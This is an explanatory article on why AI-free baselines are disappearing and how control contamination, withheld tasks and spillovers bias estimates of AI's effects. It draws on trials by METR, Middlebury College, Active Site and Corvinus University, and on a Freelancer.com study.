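# The loss of AI-free baselines for measuring AI's effects on people and data

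## What an AI-free baseline is and why it is needed

An AI-free baseline is a group, period or body of data that artificial intelligence has not influenced, and that researchers use as a point of comparison when they measure AI's effects. For example, a programmer might take 50 minutes to fix a bug with an AI assistant. To know whether the assistant saved time, researchers would need to know how long the same programmer would have taken to fix the same bug, on the same afternoon, without it. Researchers call this missing case the counterfactual. They cannot observe it, so they use an AI-free baseline as a substitute. Good substitutes become scarcer as AI spreads through offices, schools and the web.

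### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Statisticians give each person or task two potential outcomes, Y(1) with AI and Y(0) without it. The effect of AI on that person or task is Y(1) − Y(0). If the bug took 50 minutes with the assistant and would have taken 65 without it, the effect is 50 − 65, a saving of 15 minutes. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person or task, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Having the programmer fix the bug a second time does not help, because by then the programmer knows the fix.

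One way around this, which Holland called the scientific solution, is to assume that some other observation, such as yesterday's reading from the same machine, equals the missing one. The statistical solution is to estimate the average effect over a population, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for the average. The two averages can come from different people, but they don't give the effect on any single case. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how this limits claims about time saved. An experiment that runs each task only once can estimate the average saving but not the saving on any particular task, and it can only put upper and lower limits on the share of tasks where AI helped.

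Comparing different people can mislead if they choose for themselves whether to use AI. Suppose an assistant saves every programmer 10 minutes, but those who choose it would need 100 minutes without it and those who decline it need 70. The users finish in 90 minutes and the others in 70, so the assistant appears to add 20 minutes. In Holland's algebra, when the effect is the same for everyone, the observed difference equals the true effect plus the gap in Y(0) between the two groups. Here that is −10 + (100 − 70) = +20. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of how AI assistants affect software maintenance, raises the possibility that weaker Java programmers prefer AI assistants and stronger ones avoid them. If the most able people adopt AI first, the bias runs the other way and AI looks more helpful than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026)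 calls this selection bias severe wherever AI use is voluntary.

Random assignment removes the gap. If AI is assigned by coin flip, neither skill nor task difficulty can affect who gets it, and over many flips the two groups have the same Y(0) on average. The control group's average time then estimates how long the AI group would have taken without AI.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomised tasks rather than people in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed real jobs from software projects they already worked on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then allowed or forbade AI for each job. If the developers had defined their tasks after the coin flip, AI might have led them to split one job into several small ones,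 which would have raised the number of finished tasks without any gain in productivity. A company trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), randomised people instead and gave everyone the same coding task. Its control group had to switch off AI features they already had at work. Both trials are human uplift studies, which Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* as experiments that measure how far access to AI shifts people's performance relative to a counterfactual.

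Even a randomized trial must specify what Y(0) is. Holland argued that a cause has an effect only relative to another cause, so "the effect of AI" is incomplete without a statement of what AI replaces. In METR's trial, developers could not use generative AI on some tasks, but they kept older autocomplete tools and search engines, some of which use AI in the background. On the other tasks, they could choose whether to use generative AI. The trial's estimand, the exact quantity it set out to measure, was therefore the effect of allowing generative AI. It equals average completion time with generative AI allowed, divided by average time with it forbidden, minus one. Lijo would also measure the change in the rate of errors that go uncaught, since a worker who stops checking the AI's output also finishes sooner.

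The choice of comparison can determine whether an effect looks beneficial or harmful. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin observes that a chatbot companion may help someone compared with sitting alone but harm them compared with seeing friends. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI techniques that lead people to a harmful decision they "would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin finds no statement in the Act or its guidelines of which alternative to use for this comparison. A study can state which comparison it uses, though what counts as "without AI" also changes from year to year.

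### Two assumptions behind a control group

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start, so the control group must also go without the treatment during the study. If some of its members open a chatbot in another window, the group's average mixes Y(0) with Y(1) and no longer measures work without AI. Researchers call this control contamination. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where people outside the treatment group probably cannot get the drug. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats contamination as likely in online studies because anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot.

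The comparison also requires that one person's treatment not affect another person's outcome, which statisticians call the no-interference assumption. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) explains that each unit has just two potential outcomes only if other units' assignments don't affect it. Otherwise, a person's outcome depends on everyone's assignments, so each member of a team of ten has 2^10 = 1,024 potential outcomes.

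Ordinary office work can break the assumption in either direction. A programmer without AI may learn a trick from a colleague who has it, which speeds up the control group and hides part of AI's benefit. Or the same programmer may have to review the extra code that the colleague's assistant produced, which slows the control group and makes AI look better than it is. These effects are called spillovers, and they can occur even when everyone in the control group follows the rules. Randomising tasks instead of people does not solve the problem, because a developer who learns something from AI on one task may use it on a later task assigned to be done without AI. Holland calls the assumption that earlier exposure has no such lasting effect "causal transience".

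### Four kinds of baseline

A **concurrent control group** consists of people or tasks that go without AI while others have it. Researchers rely on it to measure how access to AI affects people, such as whether a programmer works faster, a student learns more, or a novice gets further with a dangerous laboratory procedure. A recession or a new version of a programming language affects both groups alike, so researchers can't mistake it for an effect of AI. When they can't randomise, researchers may still compare groups at the same date, such as occupations whose tasks AI could largely do and occupations where it could do little, but they then have to argue that the groups would have changed in the same way without AI.

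For questions about whole populations, researchers often use **a period before AI** as the baseline. They ask, for example, whether hiring of young people has fallen since chatbots arrived, or whether scientists now publish more papers or criminals steal more money. These comparisons depend on the assumption Holland called temporal stability, that the outcome without AI is the same whenever it is measured. Few social outcomes are that steady, so in practice researchers project the old trend forward and treat the projection as Y(0).

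A baseline also requires someone to have measured the problem before generative AI arrived. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, contrasts two common fears, fraud and disinformation. Fraud is illegal and costs money, so investigators were already tracking online scams and the resulting losses. Research on disinformation campaigns consists mostly of separate case studies, so there is no earlier count against which to test the claim that AI has multiplied them. Some questions need more than one baseline. To learn whether fabricated papers are eroding trust in science, researchers would want earlier rates of rejected and retracted papers as well as earlier measurements of trust.

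**A body of human-made data** is the baseline for studying the text, images, survey answers or labels that people produce. Anyone estimating how much new writing comes from AI needs writing known to be by humans to calibrate the estimate. Social scientists need survey answers that respondents thought up themselves. AI developers also need human-made data, because generative models trained repeatedly on other models' output can lose accuracy or variety, a problem called model collapse.

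*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI and language, defines the baseline as the language a field would have had if nobody had taken up machine-generated wording. A collection of old texts only approximates this baseline, because vocabulary and style would have kept changing without AI. A corpus from 2019, for example, contains none of the changes that would have happened since then anyway.

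To measure how accurate predictive software is, or to train its successor, researchers need **a record of outcomes that no model has influenced**, which means cases in which nobody acted on a prediction. Suppose a hospital's software flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, the doctors step in, and the patient recovers. In the record, the warning looks like a false alarm. Lai and colleagues name hospitals and courts among the easier places to measure change, since both keep records over time and outsiders can trace what happened in each case. But thorough records can still be influenced by a model. If a hospital has used risk scores for ten years, even a complete set of its patient files from that period contains outcomes that the scores helped to produce.

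The four kinds of baseline differ in whether researchers can create more of them. Researchers can recruit a new control group next year, if people agree to go without AI, and can pay writers to work under supervision, but data from 2019 is limited to what people kept.

### The late-2022 dividing line

Researchers who take a baseline from the past usually set the cutoff at the end of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year, free to anyone with a web browser, which let people with no technical skill have a program write whole paragraphs. The date is convenient because it is the same for everybody, researchers can use archive dates to sort documents into before and after, and none of them picked it after seeing the results.

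A good deal of AI was in use before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Machine translation had been free on the web for well over a decade, and its output sat in collections of supposedly human text. Phones suggested the next word, and Liapis and Panagopoulos cite research from 2020 on how predictive text alters what people write. One of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant that came out before ChatGPT. Recommendation systems had long been choosing much of what people watched and bought, and they matter most for records of outcomes. For example, a shop's sales figures from 2019 reflect what an algorithm put on the front page, even though chatbots had no effect on them. The cutoff for such a record is the day the institution first acted on a model's output, which need not be near 2022.

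The dividing line between before and after AI can also be set too early. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) compares the number of mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv with a weighted mix of other fields, and places the break in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. A study that counts all those years as "after AI" averages light use with heavy use and understates the later effect. But if a study waits for heavy use, more changes other than AI separate the present from the baseline. The pandemic also disrupted work and schooling in the last years before the line, so a trend that starts in 2020 may project badly. At best, a comparison of data from before and after late 2022 estimates what chatbots and their successors added to a world that already had other AI.

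### Two meanings of "contamination"

In a baseline, data contamination means that data researchers take to be human includes material AI produced or edited. A survey is contaminated, for example, if respondents pasted in a chatbot's answers. People who test AI models more often use the word to mean that test questions have leaked into a model's training data. A model trained on the questions can score well from memory, so its score is poor evidence of ability. To avoid this, *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives that generative AI produces in science, recommends held-out tasks from which researchers have explicitly excluded any overlap with the training data.

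Model output can get into human data, and human material used to test a model can get into its training data. A precaution against one problem may do nothing about the other. Essays that students posted online in 2015 contain no chatbot prose, but today's models have probably trained on them, so they are a bad test of what a model can do. Essays that students handed in last month are new to the models, but a model may have written them.

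## Experiments in which controls use AI or refuse to go without it

Researchers can recruit a new control group at any time if enough people agree to work without AI and then do so. Both conditions have become harder to meet. Some people in control groups use AI anyway, a problem called control contamination. Others decline to take part, or take part but withhold the tasks they would least like to do without AI. Contamination shrinks the measured effect, and researchers can calculate by how much if they know how many people in each group used AI. Refusal changes which people and tasks the study covers, and researchers have no measurements for those that are missing.

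### How contamination shrinks a measured effect

Suppose AI raises everyone's test score by the same amount, τ. Let p₁ be the share of the AI group that actually uses AI, and p₀ the share of the control group that does. Only users gain, so the AI group scores E[Y(0)] + p₁τ on average and the control group scores E[Y(0)] + p₀τ. Random assignment gives both groups the same E[Y(0)], which cancels when researchers subtract one average from the other:

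measured difference = τ × (p₁ − p₀)

The measured difference is the true effect multiplied by the difference between the two groups' rates of AI use. If AI adds 20 points to scores, and 90% of the AI group use it but so do 60% of the controls, the rates differ by 30 percentage points and the measured effect is 20 × 0.3 = 6 points. A tool that lowers scores by 20 points would likewise appear to lower them by 6. When a trial finds almost no effect, the reason may be that most people in both groups used AI.

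Smaller effects also need larger trials. Random noise in the difference between two averages falls with the square root of the number of participants, so the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. Detecting an effect at 30% of its full size takes 1/0.3², or about 11, times as many people as a fully separated trial, where everyone in the AI group uses AI and no control does. If scores have a standard deviation (their typical spread around the average) of 25 points, the fully separated trial needs about 25 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, while the trial with the reduced effect needs about 270.

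Few human uplift studies are that big. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the people running them, and the number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial with 110 people split evenly between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. If the share of people using AI differs by 30 percentage points between the groups, AI's true effect would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations to produce a difference that large, and hardly any tool or teaching method has an effect of that size.

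### Dividing by the gap in use

Researchers can undo the dilution by dividing the measured difference by the gap in AI use between the groups. In the example, dividing 6 points by 0.3 gives the original 20. Statisticians call this an instrumental-variables estimate.

When AI helps some people more than others, the corrected figure applies only to those who follow the researchers' instructions, whom statisticians call compliers. In the example, 30% of people are compliers, 60% use AI whichever group they are in, and 10% never use it. (The calculation assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the researchers ask.) Habitual users are equally common in both groups and use AI in both, so they add nothing to the difference between the groups, and neither do people who never use it. Suppose habitual users gain 30 points from AI and compliers gain 10. The trial then shows a difference of 0.3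 × 10 = 3 points and the correction gives 10, although the average gain among everyone who uses AI when allowed is about 23. As AI spreads, more people become habitual users, and the trial measures AI's effect on a smaller and less typical group.

The correction can't make weak evidence stronger, because it multiplies the uncertainty along with the effect. A result of 6 points, give or take 5, becomes 20 points, give or take 17. The correction also requires an accurate count of who used AI. If 60% of the controls used it but only 40% admit to it, the gap in use between the groups appears to be 50 points instead of 30, and the corrected effect comes out at 12 points instead of 20. Even an accurate yes-or-no count is crude, because it treats a control who asked a chatbot one question the same as one who used it all day.

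Finally, assignment to a group must affect scores only by changing who uses AI. This condition fails if a student resents being in the control group and stops trying, and the resulting low score makes AI look better than it is.

### Two trials that kept controls away from AI

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested whether AI helps people learn at Middlebury College in Vermont, where more than 80% of students already used it. The experiment took place in spring 2025, in two computer labs during each of eight time slots, and a random draw decided which lab allowed AI. The 211 students put their phones away and had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Two proctors in each lab watched for forbidden tools, and the software took periodic snapshots of the essays to catch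 large blocks of text that appeared all at once. The recruitment notices described a study on learning and didn't mention AI, so keen users had no reason to stay away.

About two-thirds of the students in the AI labs used the ChatGPT account they found open on their computers, compared with almost none in the other labs, a gap of 67.3 percentage points. On a test that everyone took without AI straight afterwards, the controls got 56.3% right and the AI group scored 6.7 points higher. Dividing 6.7 by 0.673 to correct for incomplete use gives an estimated effect of 10.0 points. This estimate applies to students who use AI when someone offers it, most of whom already used it often. It leaves out students who would have used AI without the offer, but so few controls used it that there were hardly any. As expected, the correction did not make the result more certain. The p-value, the probability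 of a difference at least this large if AI had no effect, was 0.034 before the correction and 0.036 after it.

Some students in the control group may have used AI. A detector flagged 12.8% of the group's text as AI-generated. Contractor and Reyes attribute this to some mix of AI use by controls, false alarms, and students who naturally write like a chatbot. However, they also cite an evaluation in which the same detector raised almost no false alarms. If one control in ten had used AI, the gap would be about 57 points and the corrected effect about 11.7.

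Proctors can't watch people throughout a trial that lasts all summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, that tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work that matters for biosecurity. The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use chatbots and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The organisers supplied everyone's laptops and blocked the controls' access to chatbots both on the laptops and on the network. Controls could read discussion forums but couldn't post questions, and nobody could use email or messaging.

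Such blocks cover only the hours people spend on site. For other hours, the researchers relied on an exit survey, in which 4 of the 76 controls reported occasional AI use, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. Refusal wasn't much of a problem either, since 64 people in each group attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

In the main result, 5.2% of the chatbot group completed the core set of tasks, against 6.6% of the controls. Contamination can't explain the lack of a benefit. Even if those four controls had used AI constantly, and everyone in the chatbot group had too, AI use in the two groups would have differed by 95 percentage points, and the measured effect would have shrunk by only a twentieth. A bigger problem is that only nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success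 rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a large hindrance to a large benefit. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, but that range (0.74 to 2.62) also includes no effect.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, the controls became more convinced that chatbots would have helped them, while people who had chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping. Controls may therefore find it harder to stay patient in a longer trial, even when they are missing little.

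### When "no AI" means ordinary tools

Researchers who bar a control group from using AI have to decide which tools count as AI. Paskov and colleagues interviewed their 16 experts in July and August 2025, after approaching 53, and sorted the difficulties the experts described by how much large language models had changed them. They placed the choice of control condition in a middle category of problems that older trials also had but that the standard remedies no longer solve. They are concerned that the control condition may no longer represent the alternative the study is meant to examine. Once everyday software includes AI, a control condition is harder to define and to keep free of contamination.

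The trials in this section differed in what they let controls use. METR let its developers keep their search engines, including the AI features. Active Site's controls could use web search and video sites but not chatbots. Middlebury's controls were given a computer with Google already open. A university course in Budapest put its controls in a lab with no internet connection, because the teachers saw no practical way to keep track of every AI tool. That control group was the most reliably AI-free during tests, but it also lost the rest of the web, so any difference from the AI group reflects the loss of both AI and the web.

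When people in the control group use ordinary office software with some AI built in, a trial estimates how much an AI assistant adds to that software, not how it compares with having no AI. Suppose a programmer needs 65 minutes for a job without any AI, 58 with ordinary software and 50 with the assistant. The assistant saves 15 minutes compared with no AI and 8 compared with ordinary software. An employer deciding whether to buy the assistant needs the 8-minute figure, because its staff won't go back to software without AI. Someone who wants to know what AI as a whole has done for programmers needs the 15-minute figure, which this trial can't provide.

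The smaller figure will also change over time. If next year's ordinary software brings the job down to 54 minutes, the same assistant will save only 4 minutes, and a reader who compares the two trials might conclude that assistants were getting worse. The remedies that Paskov and colleagues collected include agreed conventions for baselines and controls. These would make trials from the same year easier to compare, but a convention that allows ordinary tools would still need revising as those tools change.

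### METR's two developer studies

Refusal was not yet a serious obstacle in the first half of 2025, when METR ran the trial that allowed or forbade AI one task at a time. Becker and colleagues paid the 16 developers $150 an hour and collected 246 tasks averaging two hours each. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They forecast that AI would cut completion times by 24%. Economics specialists forecast a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers still believed afterward that AI had cut completion times by 20%.

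The result surprised the researchers too. They examined 20 features of the study that might have produced it and found evidence that five contributed. They also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how the developers had spent their time. They concluded that the slowdown was probably real for these people and projects, but warned that it might not hold elsewhere or for later models. The developers had mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and more than half had never used Cursor before.

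METR began a second study in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code, which write and test code with little supervision. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, submitting more than 800 tasks. METR cut the pay to $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the new data gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were declining to take part if it meant working without AI.

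| Developers | Pay per hour | Change in completion time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study (16) | $150 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, returning (10) | $50 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second study, new (47) | $50 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The estimates in the table shift from AI slowing developers down to AI speeding them up, although both later intervals are consistent with no effect. METR (2026) thinks that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but bases this largely on conversations with them and calls the new data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

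Developers could avoid working without AI at three points. Some never joined the study. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had kept some tasks out of it because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer, who avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, explained, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Others submitted tasks but didn't finish the ones randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer completed none of these.

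METR blames the refusals mainly on developers' rising expectations of AI. The lower pay probably also contributed, but it arrived together with the better tools, so the study can't separate the two causes. Task times were also harder to measure for developers who ran several agents at once, because they often worked on something else while they waited and struggled to say how long any one task had taken. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. If so, the times with and without AI are for different work.

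### What withheld tasks do to the estimate

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks, each of which takes an hour by hand. AI halves the time on 50 of them and makes no difference to the other 50. All 100 tasks would take 100 hours by hand and 75 with AI, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the remaining 75 tasks would take 75 hours by hand and 62.5 with AI, a saving of about 17%. If the developer kept out all the tasks that AI speeds up, the study would show no saving.

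The coin flip still gives a fair comparison for the tasks that were included, so 17% is correct for those tasks but not for the developer's work as a whole. Dividing by the gap in AI use doesn't help, because everyone followed the rules and the gap is already 100 percentage points. To correct the estimate, researchers would need to know how many tasks developers withheld and how much time AI would have saved on them.

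Withheld tasks and contamination can occur in the same study, and their effects multiply. In the example, AI saves an average of 15 minutes per task, but only 10 when the withheld tasks are left out. If the developer also uses AI on 40% of the tasks assigned to be done without it, the measured saving falls to 6 minutes. Dividing by the 60-point gap in AI use between the two groups of tasks corrects for the contamination but not for the withheld tasks, so it gives 10 minutes rather than 15.

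METR concludes that its second estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. This conclusion depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will shorten most. The first study gives some reason to doubt that they can, since its developers expected AI to save time and it slowed them down. But people can be wrong about the average and still rank their tasks correctly. Someone who expects AI to save 18 hours on one task and ten minutes on another will probably save more on the first. METR also points out that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias, though the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI.

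Tasks that developers abandon after random assignment bias the results more, because they make the two groups of tasks different. If developers give up on the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks left in the no-AI group are easier than those in the AI group, which makes work without AI look faster than it is.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the results, giving observed and missing tasks equal weight and making a similar adjustment for missing developers. It estimates a speed-up of 20%. The inputs deliberately lean towards large speed-ups to show how much selection could matter, and the 20% is not meant as a best guess. It is well above METR's 4% for new developers, and the data can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

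### Experiments that ask less of the controls

METR listed several ways to redesign the study, including running shorter, more intensive experiments and perhaps paying participants more. That pay could have to be high. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats that answer as weak evidence, partly because employers get much of the benefit of the tools and partly because nobody had to give up any salary. It suggests a version of the survey in which some respondents do lose AI access for a month. It also expects randomised trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

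Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop them from choosing which tasks to include in the randomisation. But each developer would then risk having to do every task in the study without AI, so even more of them might refuse to take part. Small effects would also be harder to detect, because one programmer can be several times faster than another and each would work in only one of the two groups.

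If everyone is given the same task, participants can't withhold tasks from the experiment. But the experiment is also less realistic, which is why METR had let developers choose their own work. In the 2025 paper, Becker and colleagues criticised an earlier experiment that had found a 56% speed-up, because its task, building a simple web server, was unlike most programming and probably similar to much of what the models had trained on.

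In late 2026, METR tried a fixed task and also let every participant use AI. Participants in the pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

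Participants have much less reason to refuse such a trial, and contamination means using the wrong model, which researchers can check more easily than whether somebody used any AI at all. But the trial measures the advantage of one model over another. To estimate the effect of AI itself, researchers would have to multiply the 1.8 by the speed-up that Opus 4.6 gives over no AI, on the same task and with similar people. METR's 2025 trial can't provide that number because it used older models, and its developers were doing their own jobs on software they knew well.

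Other approaches on METR's list have no control group. In the survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates for the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR explains the difference with the example of a researcher who might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour. The chart would have taken days by hand, but the researcher would not have made it without AI. Respondents also had to guess how they would have worked without AI, and the developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

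Records of what people do with AI avoid part of the memory problem, but someone must still estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR (2026) used transcripts of seven of its staff working with Claude Code in January 2026 to estimate that AI cut the time on those tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. It calls this a soft upper bound on the true gain. The transcripts cover only tasks that people chose to give to the agent, so they over-represent the tasks AI does best, whereas the developer study under-represented them.

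Evaluators can also examine a company's internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a high level of access to the company to judge how far AI was speeding up its research. Outsiders can't easily check the conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left even researchers at METR and Anthropic unsure what to make of it.

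### A university course in Budapest

Developers can turn down a study without much consequence, but for students in a compulsory control group, going without AI may affect their grades. Benedek and Sziklai (2025) report in *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* that students fought this requirement in their spring 2025 course at Corvinus University of Budapest. The course covered operations research, a branch of applied mathematics that deals with problems such as scheduling and logistics, and almost every student in it already used AI. The teachers randomly assigned half of the class to use AI in lessons and exams and had the other half take their tests offline.

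To keep grading fair, the researchers gave everyone in the lower-scoring group extra points after each test, equal to the difference between the two groups' averages. On the second midterm, the AI group averaged 11.5 points out of 18 and the offline group 5.9, so each offline student received about 5.6 extra points. The ethics board and the student council had approved the plan.

Consent was harder to arrange. The teachers expected nobody to stay in the study if students who opted out could use AI. But if opting out meant going without AI, it would not help students who objected. The teachers made the groups part of the course requirements, so students could opt out only of having their data collected.

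Complaints began in the second week. The offline students mainly objected to the extra time they had to spend studying, which no number of points could make up for, and some said that classmates with AI were mocking them online. About a dozen students went to the press, and one appealed to Hungary's state secretary for higher education, who wrote that the experiment might harm students' equal chances. A week before the exam period, the university merged the groups and allowed everyone to use AI in the final exam. The teachers had argued that banning it for everyone would be fairer, but the university's lawyers replied that the perception of fairness needed to be restored.

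The change ruined the main comparison. Benedek and Sziklai had planned to measure learning with a paper test of 50 true-or-false questions, which everyone would take without AI. They expected the offline group to do better, but it did slightly worse, averaging 27.7 correct answers against 30.1. Most students do the bulk of their studying in the exam period, and the offline students had just learned that they could use AI in the exam, so nobody can tell whether AI made no difference to learning or the merger removed the difference.

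Benedek and Sziklai still conclude that uncontrolled AI use lowers knowledge substantially, by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points compared with earlier years. Guessing alone would get 25 answers right, so both groups did badly. But the paper test was worth only 10 of the course's 100 points, and the teachers had designed it so that students could ignore it and still get a top grade. Earlier classes had taken a different kind of exam, which makes them a poor baseline. The low scores may reflect how little students prepared as well as how little they knew.

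Benedek and Sziklai recommend announcing future experiments before students register and offering a real alternative, such as an oral exam. They also suggest swapping the two groups halfway through, so that each student goes without AI for only half the course. Students might still complain if the harder topics fell in their half without AI, and whatever they learned or failed to learn in the first half would carry over into the second. Allowing AI to everyone in one half and to no one in the other would treat all students alike, but a difference in scores between the halves might then come from the material.

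## Effects that reach people who do not use AI

A control group that uses no AI for an entire study can still be a poor baseline for life before AI, because its members compete for the same jobs as people who use AI, and the same employers read their applications. Closer supervision can reduce control contamination, in which members of the control group use AI themselves, but it does not prevent these spillovers.

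### Own use and other people's use

Describing spillovers requires a second entry in the notation Y(1) and Y(0). Y(d, m) is a person's outcome, where d is 1 if they use AI and 0 if not, and m is the share of other people in the same market who use it. This assumes that only the number of other users matters, not who they are. Before AI, everyone's outcome was Y(0, 0). Today it is Y(1, m) for users and Y(0, m) for non-users.

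A comparison of users with non-users estimates Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), the effect of a person's own use at the current level of adoption. The effect of AI's arrival on a user is a different quantity:

Y(1, m) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] + [Y(0, m) − Y(0, 0)]

For a person who uses AI, the total effect of AI's arrival is the effect of their own use plus the spillover, Y(0, m) − Y(0, 0). For a non-user, the spillover is the whole effect. Comparing users with non-users cancels out the spillover because both groups live with the same level of AI use around them, m.

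If 100 equally good applicants compete for 10 jobs without AI, each has a 10% chance. Half of them then get a tool that improves applications, and 6 of the 50 users and 4 of the 50 non-users find jobs, which is 12% and 8%. Employers still hire 10 people, but users' chances have risen by 2 percentage points and non-users' chances have fallen by 2. If all 100 applicants had the tool, there would still be 10 jobs, and each applicant would again have a 10% chance. Anyone who mistook the 4-point gap between users and non-users for the effect of the tool's arrival might instead expect four more people to find work.

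Choosing the users by coin flip would not change this. Random assignment makes the two groups equally able, so the 4-point gap correctly measures only how much the tool helps an applicant when half the competition has it. The gap also depends on how many applicants have the tool. If a user is always one and a half times as likely to get a job as a non-user, the first applicant with the tool has a chance of about 15% against 10% for everyone else, a gap of 5 points. Once 99 applicants have it, their chance is about 10% and that of the one remaining non-user is about 6.7%, a gap of 3.3 points. A non-user's chance has fallen by a third, which researchers can't learn from the gap at any single date.

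When spillovers help non-users, for instance because AI users create work for them, the gap understates the benefit of AI's arrival.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied a market much like the one in the example. On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a cover letter. On 19 April 2023 the site launched the AI Bid Writer, which writes a letter to fit the job advert with one click. The site had not announced the tool in advance, and offered it only to freelancers on the Plus membership plan ($8.95 a month) or higher. Employers could not see a bidder's plan or whether the tool had written a letter.

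The data cover 5.8 million bids for 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023, or about 51 bids per job. Almost two-thirds of freelancers with access tried the tool, and after the launch it helped to write about one in six of all letters. Cui and colleagues gave each letter a "tailoring" score from 0 to 1, based on how closely its words matched those in the job advert, with rarer words given more weight. Before the launch, bids with better-tailored letters were more likely to win, even among bids by the same freelancer.

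Cui and colleagues used difference-in-differences to estimate how access to the tool affected freelancers. This method compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected group. They followed 3,853 freelancers with access and 14,395 without. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the tool. This assumption was harder to defend than usual because OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, five weeks before the tool's launch, and paying members might have adopted GPT-4 faster. The researchers therefore assumed that GPT-4's effect had settled within a month.

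Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. Many freelancers with access didn't use the tool, and after correcting for this, the researchers estimated that using it raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. The results for callbacks, in which an employer opens a private conversation with a bidder, were much weaker. Access raised the chance of a callback by 0.38 percentage points from a base of about 7.4%. The estimate would have been twice as large without the allowance for GPT-4, and modest departures from the assumption of equal trends could eliminate it. Cui and colleagues call the callback result suggestive.

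In an appendix they work out what such an estimate means when the tool changes the whole market. They write m₀ for the market before the tool and m₁ for the market after it. Freelancers with access went from Y(0, m₀) to Y(1, m₁), and those without went from Y(0, m₀) to Y(0, m₁). The difference between these two changes equals

(effect of access in the new market) + (spillover on those with access − spillover on those without)

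In the hiring example, users went from 10% to 12% and non-users from 10% to 8%, so difference-in-differences gives 2 − (−2) = 4 points. Users would also have fallen to 8% if they had not used the tool, so the spillover is the same for both groups and cancels out. The 4 points therefore measure only the effect of using the tool oneself, not the 2 points that non-users lost.

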